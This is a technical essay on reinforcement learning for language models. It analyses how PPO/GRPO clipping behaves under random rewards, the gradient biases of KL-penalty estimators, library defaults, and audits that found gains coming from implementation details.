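For a sampled action with advantage $A$ and probability ratio $\rho$, PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big).$$

With the common setting $\epsilon = 0.2$, the clipping range is 0.8 to 1.2. The two terms are equal inside this range, so the gradient is $A\nabla\rho$, as in the unclipped surrogate. Outside it, the gradient depends on which term is smaller.

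| Advantage | Ratio | Smaller term | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above $1+\epsilon$ | $(1+\epsilon)A$ | Zero |
| Positive | Below $1-\epsilon$ | $\rho A$ | $A\nabla\rho$, which raises the ratio |
| Negative | Above $1+\epsilon$ | $\rho A$ | $A\nabla\rho$, which lowers the ratio |
| Negative | Below $1-\epsilon$ | $(1-\epsilon)A$ | Zero |

Clipping removes the gradient only when the policy has moved far in the direction the advantage favours. If the policy has moved far in the opposite direction, the full gradient remains and brings it back.

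Every ratio is 1 on the first step after sampling, so an implementation that takes one step per batch never clips, unless small numerical differences in how it computes the two probabilities move a ratio outside the clipping range.

### Ratios outside the range

Clipping changes the gradient but does not restrict the policy. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the sampled action has a positive advantage and probability $p = \sigma(\theta)$, with $\theta = 0$. A step that raises $\theta$ by 1 raises the probability to 0.73 and the ratio to 1.46. Clipping then makes this sample's gradient zero, so its term does not reduce the ratio. The ratio can keep growing, because updates for other samples change the same parameters and Adam's momentum keeps applying earlier gradients for several steps.

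In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019), Yuhui Wang and colleagues showed that PPO can push a ratio further out after it has left the clipping range, and they found many such ratios when they trained simulated robots. They also showed that limiting the ratios of sampled actions does not limit the KL divergence. Suppose the old policy has probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the batch contains only the first action. The new policy can leave that action at 0.5 and cut the second to 0.0001. The sampled action's ratio is still exactly 1, but the divergence is about 1.8, far above TRPO's usual limit of 0.01. Wang and colleagues proposed replacing the flat part of the objective with a slope that pushes the ratio back, and applying it when the KL divergence is too large.

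Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt reported related failures in 2020, on tasks outside the standard benchmarks. After one bad step, the clipped objective could leave the policy with no gradient to correct it, and a KL penalty prevented this. Some implementations also stop reusing a batch once the KL divergence passes a limit, including the version of PPO that Zhang and colleagues used in the discounting experiments. This rule limits how far the policy moves more directly than clipping does.

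### Random rewards as a test

Whether clipping also affects the direction of learning is hard to see in ordinary training, because the rewards drive most of the change. Suppose instead that a coin toss decides each response's reward. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so the advantages average zero and are independent of the responses. The expected unclipped update is then

$$\mathbb{E}[A\,\nabla\rho] = \mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla\rho] = 0.$$

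Any systematic change in the policy must come from another part of the algorithm. Clipping is an obvious candidate because it treats positive and negative advantages differently outside the clipping range.

Its average effect is easy to calculate for a response that the optimiser has not yet used, but whose ratios have moved because of earlier steps on the rest of the batch. Let $c$ be half the average size of an advantage. Averaged over the coin tosses, a token's term in the clipped objective is

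$$c\,\big[\min(\rho,\,1+\epsilon) - \max(\rho,\,1-\epsilon)\big].$$

This is zero inside the range and $-c$ times the distance to the nearer limit outside it. With random rewards, clipping therefore acts on average as a penalty for leaving the range. Only samples with a negative advantage pull a high ratio back, and they carry half of the total weight.

The penalty affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. If a token's old probability is above $1/1.2$, or about 0.83, the ratio of its new probability to its old one can never reach 1.2, because the new probability would have to exceed 1. Clipping can therefore oppose a fall in that token's probability but never a rise. A token with an old probability of 0.01 reaches the upper limit when its probability rises to 0.012. This asymmetry could strengthen the model's existing tendencies.

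### Accuracy gains from a coin toss

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that introduced GRPO, ran this test on language models in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO without a KL penalty, and replaced the correctness check with less informative rewards. Before this training, the model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

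| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Rewards like the coin toss nearly always failed to improve Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained much less on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model's training data. The four substitutes for the correctness check changed its accuracy there by between $-0.4$ and $+4.5$ points.

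Much of the improvement came from the model writing code more often. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its answers, although it could not run the code. It got 60.9 per cent of those answers right, compared with 28.0 per cent of the others. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6 per cent. When Shao and colleagues made the original model begin every answer by announcing a solution in Python, its accuracy rose to 64.4 per cent without further training. The starting score therefore depends heavily on the prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu list *Spurious Rewards* among papers whose reported scores differ from official or standardised ones, so part of the gain may reflect how the researchers tested the original model.

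Shao and colleagues proposed clipping as the reason random rewards favoured code at all. Each batch contained 64 prompts with 16 responses each and was split into eight steps of 128 responses, so clipping could act on the last seven. They then removed clipping, either by switching it off or by changing the batch size or the number of responses per step so that each batch allowed only one step. None of these runs reproduced the rise within 650 steps. With other random seeds, however, unclipped runs sometimes improved and sometimes got worse, so the comparison is weak evidence that clipping was the cause. The paper's first version called the clipping explanation a conjecture, while the February 2026 revision presents it as shown.

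In their experiments, accuracy also rose when each response had only a one in a thousand chance of a reward, which is hard to explain by clipping. At the batch sizes above, only about one prompt per batch then has responses with unequal rewards, and all the others have advantages of zero. Clipping can affect that prompt's responses only if the policy has changed since generating them, and little besides the optimiser's momentum could have changed it. Accuracy in these runs fluctuated for a while before it rose, which suggests that chance played a large part in the gain.

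### The reply of December 2025

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the coin-toss experiment on the same model but concluded that clipping gives the model no useful signal. Clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens, and accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. They also proved that, at these settings, the average size of the unclipped term is at least 17 times that of the correction from the upper limit.

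The bound supports this conclusion less strongly than the runs do, because it compares only the sizes of the two terms. The larger term is noise with a random sign and an average of zero, so its total grows with the square root of the number of updates. If the smaller term, the correction, always pointed the same way, its total would grow in proportion to the number of updates and would exceed the noise after about $17^2$, or 290, updates. The correction may not always point the same way, so this does not show that clipping matters, but the ratio of sizes cannot rule it out.

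Chen and colleagues instead attribute the gains to the accuracy of the starting model. A model that is usually right produces few wrong responses for the coin to reward, so random rewards do it less damage. They measure this damage as the total advantage that correct responses lose when coin tosses replace true rewards. But random rewards give correct responses no advantage on average, so the expected loss always equals the total advantage that true rewards would have given them. If 12 of 16 responses are correct, for example, both are 3 (before the division by the standard deviation). Accurate models lose less only because true rewards would have given their correct responses less total advantage. Shao and colleagues had already objected on similar grounds that if most of the rewarded responses are correct, so are most of the penalised ones. The account may explain why accurate models train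 more steadily on random rewards, but not why their accuracy should rise.

The experiments show that the effect also occurs in models other than Qwen. Without clipping, a version of Llama trained on a reasoning model's answers rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent on MATH-500 within 100 steps. At about step 150, its gradients exploded and its accuracy collapsed. Clipping was originally meant to guard against large steps, and it would have been useful for that here.

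### Clipping and entropy

Chen and colleagues did find one systematic effect. Under random rewards, the policy's entropy fell in runs with clipping and rose in runs without it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, traced this to the two clipping limits, finding that the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it.

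The average penalty derived above explains why. Suppose one token has most of the probability and many others share the rest. Random updates easily change a rare token's probability by more than 20 per cent. When it rises that far, the upper limit pushes it back down and returns probability to the dominant token, which makes the policy less random. When it falls that far, the lower limit pushes it back up.

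Park and colleagues found that when both limits are set at the usual 20 per cent, the upper one has the larger effect, so entropy falls. One reason may be that the gradient of $\rho$ is $\rho\nabla\log\pi$, so the push on the log-probability just outside the range is proportional to about 1.2 at the upper end and 0.8 at the lower end.

Their proof requires a dominant token, which for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens means one with a probability of at least about 98.7 per cent. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, 63 per cent of positions had a token with a probability above 99 per cent at the start, and 86 per cent did after 360 steps. The theorem therefore covers most positions, but these positions have little entropy to lose. To check the role of the dominant token, they also trained a model with newly initialised weights, whose predictions are nearly uniform. Its entropy stayed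 roughly constant.

Park and colleagues ran a more direct test with correct rewards and the AdamW optimiser. After one ordinary update, they saved the model and the optimiser's state, then ran the second update four times from that point, with neither clipping limit, only the upper, only the lower, and both. Adding the upper limit lowered average entropy by about 0.0015, and adding the lower one raised it by about 0.0006. Each limit changed entropy in the same direction whether or not the other was active. Since everything else was identical, this is good evidence that clipping caused the changes, at least for that update.

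The effect also matters in full training runs with correct rewards. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct three times under each of three rules and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems.

| Clipping rule | Accuracy of a single attempt (%) | At least one correct answer in 32 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits | 38.0 ± 1.0 | 53.5 ± 2.7 |
| No lower limit | 35.6 ± 1.8 | 50.2 ± 4.7 |
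| No upper limit | 38.2 ± 3.1 | 58.5 ± 2.6 |

Removing the upper limit left single-attempt accuracy about the same but made the answers more varied, which gave the model more chances to find a correct one. DAPO had already raised the upper limit to prevent entropy collapse. Entropy still fell in the runs without an upper limit, because correct rewards themselves make a model more certain.

Clipping thus has an effect similar to an entropy term, although the stated objective contains none. The clipping range is centred on the policy that collected the latest batch, so it moves during training. Clipping therefore does not define a fixed target policy, unlike the maximum-entropy objective or the KL penalty.

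Lower entropy does not explain the accuracy gains, because a model that becomes more certain improves only if the answers it already prefers are right. With clipping, random rewards reduced entropy in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, but Shao and colleagues found that accuracy rose mainly in the Qwen models.

### Why small steps hide the effect

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict these findings in *Rate or Fate?*, which analyses GRPO with a grader that makes mistakes. Let $J$ be the proportion of correct responses that the grader passes minus the proportion of wrong responses that it passes. In their model, the expected change in the success rate has the same sign as $J$, and it is zero if the grader decides by coin toss. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs with artificial grading errors, accuracy rose for positive $J$ and fell for negative $J$, as predicted.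 If the step size $\eta$ is much smaller than the clipping range, clipping contributes at most a term of order $\eta^2$, so it does not change the leading term of this calculation.

The results are compatible because the leading term, which is proportional to $\eta$, outweighs the rest when the grader is informative and steps are small, but is zero when rewards are random, so only smaller effects remain. Real training also does not fully meet the condition on step size, since clipping acts on some tokens.

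Random motion also has an effect of order $\eta^2$. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that an update can average zero and still change average behaviour. Suppose a model succeeds with probability $\sigma(\theta) = 0.1$ and a random update moves $\theta$ up or down by 1 with equal chance. The success rate becomes either 0.232 or 0.039, which averages 0.136. If the success rate had started above one half, the average would have fallen. Random updates can therefore raise or lower average accuracy without clipping, depending on the starting model.

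### Gains without clipping

Mao and colleagues tested how much the starting model matters by training two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B on arithmetic problems. One came from the end of the model's main pretraining, and the other had trained on 5 billion more tokens from a new data mixture with more material on specific tasks. In each of 16 pairs of runs, both checkpoints learned from the same stored responses with the same random rewards.

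| Source of the responses | Average gain, earlier checkpoint | Average gain, later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later checkpoint | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

Within each pair, the same proportion of wrong responses happened to earn a reward, so Chen and colleagues' account cannot explain the difference between the two learners. Individual runs also varied widely around the averages. In the best run, the later checkpoint went from solving 13.5 per cent of the problems to solving 80.0 per cent, using responses from the earlier checkpoint, which solved only 2.5 per cent itself.

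The results also depended on the prompts. A checkpoint from later in training started at 20.5 per cent and learned from prompts made of random tokens. When an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the random tokens, the best of 32 runs reached 68.5 per cent. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23 per cent.

In an earlier set of 55 runs, Mao and colleagues recorded no ratio outside the clipping range in any of 27,500 steps. Some of the runs with random rewards still improved, so clipping is not necessary for the gains. Chance alone may not explain these gains, however, because the runs with random rewards also included a small penalty term whose average effect need not be zero.

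### Where the results agree

All of these studies accept that random rewards give an expected update of zero before clipping, and that the result depends strongly on the starting model. All three sets of random-reward experiments include successes without clipping, even those of Shao and colleagues, who proposed clipping as the cause.

No one has found that clipping gives a model information about which answers are correct. Mao and colleagues prove that the whole training procedure can't provide this information as long as the correct answers play no part in the rewards, the updates or the decision when to stop. If one changed the answer key and repeated a run with the same random draws, every update would be the same, even in a run that had raised accuracy.

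The evidence that clipping changes entropy is much stronger than the evidence that it raises accuracy. The entropy effect has a clear mechanism and appears in a controlled comparison of single updates and in longer runs with either random or correct rewards. Clipping therefore does more than limit the step, but whether its effect on entropy helps depends on what the model already tends to do.

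## Whether the KL penalty in the code is the one in the formula

A KL penalty, unlike clipping, is meant to lead to a fixed target policy, but it does so only if the code follows the penalty's gradient. The usual implementation for language models follows the gradient of a different penalty. Another common implementation applies no penalty on average, and a third can push the policy away from the reference policy.

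### Two estimates and two placements

The intended penalty is the divergence from policy to reference,

$$D = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big].$$

Computing it exactly would require a sum over every possible response, so programmers estimate it from the responses the model has sampled. Let $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$ for a sampled token. The two most common estimates are

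$$\text{K1} = -\log u, \qquad \text{K3} = u - 1 - \log u.$$

K1 and K3 both average to $D$ when the samples come from $\pi$. For K1, this is the definition of $D$. K3 adds $u-1$, which averages to zero because $\sum_y \pi(y)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y) = 1$. K3 became popular because it is never negative and is usually less noisy than K1.

The code can put the estimate in the reward or in the loss. Early work on learning from human feedback subtracted $\beta$ times the estimate from the reward and treated the result as a fixed number. GRPO adds $\beta$ times the K3 estimate to the loss, and automatic differentiation computes the estimate's gradient.

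### Why an unbiased estimate can have a biased gradient

Let $k(y)$ be either estimate. Its average, $\sum_y \pi(y)k(y)$, depends on the parameters in two ways, because the policy determines both how often each response occurs and the value of $k$ for that response. The product rule gives

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[k] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla k] + \mathbb{E}[k\,\nabla\log\pi].$$

Automatic differentiation differentiates $k$ for each response in an existing batch. This gives the first term but omits the policy's effect on which responses appeared. Putting the estimate in the reward gives only the second term.

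For K1, the first term is $\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi] = \sum_y\nabla\pi(y) = 0$. K1 in the loss therefore adds noise but no penalty, while K1 in the reward gives the whole gradient of $D$. For K3, $\nabla k = (1-u)\nabla\log\pi$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla k] = -\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) = \nabla D_{\text{opp}}, \qquad D_{\text{opp}} = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

When the K3 estimator is used in the loss, its expected gradient is that of the opposite divergence, $D_{\text{opp}}$, from reference to policy. When it is used in the reward, the expected gradient is $\nabla D - \nabla D_{\text{opp}}$, where $D$ is the divergence from policy to reference.

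The table shows the weight each version puts on a sampled token's score. A positive weight lowers the token's probability and a negative one raises it.

| Token's probability relative to the reference | K1 in reward | K1 in loss | K3 in reward | K3 in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.30 | 1 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| 1.1 times | 0.095 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.091 |
| One tenth | −2.30 | 1 | 6.70 | −9.00 |

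K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both push a token's probability back towards its reference value, with nearly equal force when it has moved only slightly. K3 in the reward pushes hardest on the token whose probability has already fallen to a tenth, and it pushes that probability further down. Suppose the reference model gives two tokens equal probability. The quantity that K3 in the reward reduces, $D - D_{\text{opp}}$, is 0 at the reference, but $-0.14$ when one token has a probability of 0.9 and $-0.98$ at 0.99. This quantity has no minimum, so the penalty rewards the policy for moving away from the reference.

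Tang and Munos (2025) derived the results for the loss in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* and identified the mistake in several open-source projects. They call the restraining effect of K3 in the loss incidental. The term $u-1$ is added to K1 only to reduce noise. Adding any multiple $\lambda(u-1)$ leaves K1's average unchanged, but the gradient of the resulting loss term is $\lambda\nabla D_{\text{opp}}$, so the strength of the penalty depends on $\lambda$.

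They also point out that K2, half the squared log ratio, is a biased estimate of $D$ but has an unbiased gradient when placed in the loss. How accurately a term estimates $D$ is therefore a poor guide to whether it belongs in the loss, as Kezhao Liu also argues.

### The optimum of the opposite penalty

For a single choice, K3 in the loss fits the different-objective view, since it maximises $\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta D_{\text{opp}}$. Tang and Munos give the optimum as

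$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - R(y)},$$

where the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Responses with equal rewards keep their reference proportions, as they do under the intended penalty, but the balance between good and bad responses is different. Take the earlier example of a problem that the reference model solves 1 per cent of the time, and treat the whole response as one choice.

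| $\beta$ | Best success rate, intended penalty | Best success rate, opposite penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The opposite divergence increases little when a rare response becomes common, but it becomes infinite if the policy assigns zero probability to a response that the reference model sometimes produces. Compared with the formula's penalty, it therefore allows much more learning when the coefficient is large, but leaves more wrong answers when the coefficient is moderate. At a coefficient of 0.001, a common setting, the two optima are almost the same.

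Tang and Munos tested this on a task with 100 possible actions, where they could compute the optimum for each direction of the KL penalty. Training with the K3 estimator in the loss approached the optimum for the opposite direction from the one intended. Its distance from the intended optimum levelled off, however many samples they used per update.

Responses with many tokens add a further complication. The usual code applies the estimate to each token separately, so on fresh data the expected gradient is

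$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim\pi}\Big[\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. The policy's own samples supply that text, but the gradient ignores the policy's influence on it. An early token that leads to heavily penalised text bears none of the later cost. PPO's entropy bonus has the same structure, so K3 in the loss, like that bonus, is generally not the gradient of any objective when responses have more than one token. K2 in the loss has this problem too when the code applies it token by token. K1 in the reward avoids it if each token bears the cost of all the tokens after it.

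### What happened in training

Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 7,500 problems from MATH. With K1 in the loss, the model moved furthest from the reference for a given reward, as expected of a penalty with no average effect. K3 in the loss and a correct token-level gradient gave about the same trade-off between reward and divergence. Tang and Munos suggest this is because the model stayed so close to the reference that the two divergences were nearly equal.

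They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising $D$ alone. The two models started far apart, and training with K3 in the loss made little progress. This may be because K3 in the loss can never give a weight above 1, whereas the correct weight is 6.9 for a token that the small model uses 1,000 times as often as the large one. The correct token-level gradient reduced $D$, and gradients that included the effect on later tokens reduced it faster.

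Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared all four combinations. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with $\beta$ set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They used RLOO with five responses per prompt and did not reuse data.

| Estimate and placement | Expected gradient for a single choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | $\nabla D$ | Stable, with the highest scores |
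| K1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable at several values of $\beta$ |
| K3 in the reward | $\nabla D - \nabla D_{\text{opp}}$ | Partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ |
| K3 in the loss | $\nabla D_{\text{opp}}$ | Stable, with lower scores |

With K1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every value of $\beta$ except 0.1. Where training was stable, the results resembled those of training without a penalty. At $\beta = 0.05$, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss on average for both models. For Qwen, the relative improvement was 6 per cent on mathematics and 19 per cent on college physics, chemistry and biology, which the training had not covered. For Llama, it was 16 per cent on mathematics and 4 per cent on the science subjects.

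These scores do not isolate the effect of the bias. The same $\beta$ does not give the two penalties the same strength, and both versions improved as $\beta$ fell to 0.05, the lowest value tested, so neither had clearly reached its best setting. A more informative test put K3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient. In 150-step runs with Qwen, this always beat K3 in the loss alone. These two setups used the same estimate, so the weakness came from the incomplete gradient and not from K3 itself.

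Shah and colleagues' results do not support their general conclusion that following an update that is not a gradient leads to instability. With K3 in the loss, the expected update is not the gradient of any function when responses are longer than one token, yet training was stable. With K1 in the loss, the expected update is the gradient of the unpenalised return, yet training was often unstable, probably because K1 adds noise. A biased gradient can be harmless if it still pulls the policy back towards the reference, as K3 in the loss does. K3 in the reward, the version that collapsed, can push the policy away from the reference.

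A more accurate penalty does not necessarily improve task accuracy either, since the penalty trades reward for closeness to the reference. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, the model did best with no penalty. The penalty was more useful when they trained on responses from an older version of the policy. In that setting, training on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, was unstable without a penalty. Using K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss stabilised it, though neither gives an exact gradient on old data.

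K3 does not always work well in the loss. For diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens in no fixed order, *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that only K2 allowed stable and effective learning. The method applies the estimate to whole responses, so K3 includes the ratio of two whole-response probabilities, which can be enormous. If the policy makes a response $e^{20}$ times less likely than the reference does, the weight on the gradient of the response's log-probability is about $-5\times10^8$ under K3 and $-20$ under K2.

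### Dividing a penalty by the group's standard deviation

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, notes that nearly every GRPO implementation uses K3 in the loss, and recommends moving the penalty to the reward. But Shah and colleagues tested that placement with RLOO and Dr. GRPO, which do not divide by the group's standard deviation. In standard GRPO, this division also rescales a penalty placed in the reward.

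Let $k_i$ be the sum of K1 over the tokens of response $i$. With the penalty in the reward, GRPO's advantage is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \beta k_i - \mathrm{mean}(R-\beta k)}{\mathrm{std}(R-\beta k)}.$$

When some responses are right and others wrong, a small penalty barely changes the denominator, which is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in a large group with success rate $p$. The penalty's effective coefficient is then about $2\beta$ at $p = 0.5$ and $7\beta$ at $p = 0.02$. If all responses have the same reward, $R$ cancels out, and so does $\beta$:

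$$\hat A_i = -\frac{k_i-\mathrm{mean}(k)}{\mathrm{std}(k)}.$$

This group would contribute nothing without the penalty. Adding the penalty makes it produce a full-sized update based only on the penalty, however small $\beta$ is, unless the constant that GRPO adds to the denominator is larger than the spread of $\beta k$. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44 per cent of groups of eight would have equal rewards, so the effect could be large.

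Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that GRPO with the penalty in the reward collapsed on all three Qwen3 models they trained. They attribute this to the curved arcsine objective, under which subtracting the penalty before the division differs from subtracting it from the objective. The full-sized updates from groups with equal rewards may also have contributed.

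Their alternative, FRPO, computes GRPO's advantage from the original rewards and then subtracts, for each token, $\beta$ times the sum of K1 over that token and all later ones. This restores the penalty that the loss omits, and the division does not rescale it. The table gives the percentage of problems with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts.

| Model and benchmark | GRPO, no penalty | GRPO, penalty in the loss | FRPO |
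|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, MATH-500 | 91.6 | 90.2 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, AIME 2025 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 86.2 | 91.1 | 92.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 34.2 | 50.9 | 42.2 |

FRPO, which uses the theoretically correct gradient, scored higher than putting the KL penalty in the loss on all six benchmarks with the largest model, but on only two of the six with the 4-billion-parameter model.

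### Other repairs

A correct gradient is also possible with the penalty in the loss. If the code multiplies the estimate by the probability ratio $\rho$, then

$$\nabla(\rho k) = \rho\,\big(\nabla k + k\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta\big),$$

which contains both terms of the product rule. Applied token by token, this also corrects each token's choice for old data, though it still omits the effect on later text. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) reduces the noise by summing the divergence exactly over the most likely tokens at each position and sampling only from the rest. It proves that both the value and the gradient of this estimate are unbiased at each position.

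Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, replaces the penalty with a regression. Let $\mu$ be the policy that generated the data. The best policy under a KL penalty for leaving $\mu$ satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\mu(y)} = R(y) - c$$

for some constant $c$ that depends on the prompt. The method, KLPO, fits an equation of this form by least squares, mainly at the level of single tokens. Since $\mu$ does not depend on the parameters being trained, automatic differentiation omits nothing.

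However, the constant involves a KL divergence, and estimating it can introduce another bias into the gradient. Differentiating a squared error $(a+\hat k)^2$ gives $2(a+\hat k)\nabla\hat k$. If both factors use the same samples, their errors are correlated, so the average of the product is not the product of the averages. Zhang removes this bias by using separate samples for each factor.

KLPO also changes the target by measuring divergence from the policy that collected the data. This target moves during training, so it does not keep the model close to its original behaviour. If the network cannot represent the target exactly, the regression and the penalised return can have different optima. The work is theoretical, and Zhang leaves large-scale experiments for later.

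### What training libraries do by default

Several widely used libraries now leave the penalty out by default. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation defines the penalty in the TRL library as the K3 estimator, added to the loss, but gives a default of $\beta = 0$ and cites studies that found the penalty unnecessary for GRPO. Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation* gives the same default and notes that it saves memory, because the software does not have to load a reference model.

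Users who want the penalty usually get the biased version. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives an example recipe in the style of DeepSeek-R1 that sets $\beta$ to 0.001. TRL's *Paper Index* describes an option that corrects the bias, but users have to turn it on.

In verl, another popular library, the penalty in the loss is off by default, but the configuration file includes a comment that users should turn it on for GRPO. As of October 2026, verl's *Config Explanation* lists K3 as the default estimate and 0.001 as the coefficient. If a user adds a plus sign to the estimate's name, verl reports the same value but uses K2's gradient, which is unbiased for each token.

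Defaults still vary between libraries. EasyDeL, a smaller library, sets $\beta$ to 0.04 for GRPO. Two papers that report using GRPO with default settings may therefore have optimised different objectives, one with a KL penalty and one without.

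## Whether measured gains come from the objective or from the code

Researchers usually credit an algorithm's results to its published formula. This assumes that the program computes the formula and that its updates are accurate enough for the formula to affect the results. Several audits between 2018 and 2020 checked both assumptions and found noisy gradients and large effects from implementation details that the original papers barely mentioned. Later studies have repeated some of the measurements. It is harder to say whether these findings count against the view that agents ascend the expected return.

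### A variance reduction that was a bias

A baseline that depends on the sampled action normally biases the update. Around 2017, several teams used such baselines anyway and added a correction. With a learned baseline $\phi(s,a)$ and an estimated advantage $\hat A$, their update was

$$\big(\hat A - \phi(s,a)\big)\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s) + \nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{a}[\phi(s,a)].$$

The two $\phi$ terms cancel on average, so they add no bias. If $\phi$ predicts the advantage well, the first term is small and adds little noise. The teams reported much lower variance and faster learning.

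*The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) splits the variance of the policy-gradient estimate into three parts, which come from the states the agent visits, the action it samples in each state, and what happens afterwards. An action-dependent baseline can reduce only the second part. On Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot, the third part was much larger than the second when the advantages came from complete returns, so even a perfect action-dependent baseline would have helped little. With generalized advantage estimation, a perfect action-dependent baseline would have helped, but a learned one left about as much variance as a baseline that depends only on the state.

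To find out why the methods had nevertheless worked, Tucker and colleagues read the published code. Q-Prop, which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2017, divided the first term by the standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ of $\hat A-\phi$ in the batch, but did not divide the correction. If we treat $\hat\sigma$ as fixed, the expected update is

$$\frac{1}{\hat\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat A\,\nabla\log\pi\big] + \Big(1-\frac{1}{\hat\sigma}\Big)\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_a[\phi]\big].$$

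When $\hat\sigma = 10$, the learned baseline's gradient gets nine tenths of the weight. The weighting also depends on reward scale, because doubling every reward would double $\hat\sigma$.

Dividing both terms by $\hat\sigma$ removes this bias. Over ten random seeds, the corrected Q-Prop did about as well as TRPO on Humanoid and HalfCheetah, and the biased original beat both. On CartPole, all three performed almost the same. Q-Prop's gain over TRPO therefore came from code that departed from the published update.

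The audit found different problems in two other projects. One team reported variance reductions of up to six orders of magnitude, but its value network fitted the returns poorly. An ordinary baseline achieved a similar reduction. Another team's code measured the variance of an estimator that neither of the compared methods used. After corrections, that team's method was no better than an ordinary baseline on continuous-control tasks.

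Better estimates helped in one example from the same audit, so these results do not show that accurate gradients are unimportant. The robots' episodes end after 1000 steps, and a standard value network does not account for how much time is left. Tucker and colleagues added the remaining time to the network's formula. This reduced its errors without adding bias, and TRPO with the new network outperformed ordinary TRPO on all three robots they tested.

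### How well gradient estimates agree

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, published later in 2018, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues measured the noise in the updates directly. They kept a policy fixed, collected many separate batches and computed a gradient estimate from each. They then measured the cosine between pairs of estimates, which is 1 if the two point the same way and close to 0 if they are unrelated. They also compared the estimates with a nearly noise-free one from ten million samples.

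Standard code for simulated robots uses about 2,000 samples per update. Gradient estimates from that many samples agreed poorly with one another and with the gradient computed from ten million samples. The value network, which is supposed to reduce the variance of these estimates, was off by about 50 per cent from the true values. It did reduce the variance, but much less than the true value function would have.

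Ilyas and colleagues also plotted the surrogate objective and the true return as they varied the policy's parameters around their current values. A step that raised the surrogate could lower the return. *Cliff Diving* (Sullivan, Terry and colleagues, 2022) describes these plots as showing that gradient estimates from few samples rarely led to better policies than a random direction did.

*Task-optimal data-driven surrogate models for eNMPC via differentiable simulation and optimization* (2024) reports that 100 PPO gradient estimates, taken at one fixed policy on a process-control problem, had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.22. A method that differentiates through the simulator reached 0.94 and also learned more reliably.

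To interpret such figures, suppose that each estimate is the average gradient $g$ plus independent noise, whose expected squared length is $n$ times that of $g$. In a network with many parameters, the cosine between two estimates is then about

$$r = \frac{1}{1+n},$$

and the cosine between one estimate and $g$ is about $\sqrt r$. A pairwise cosine of 0.22 thus means that a typical estimate has a cosine of 0.47 with the average gradient, an angle of about 62 degrees.

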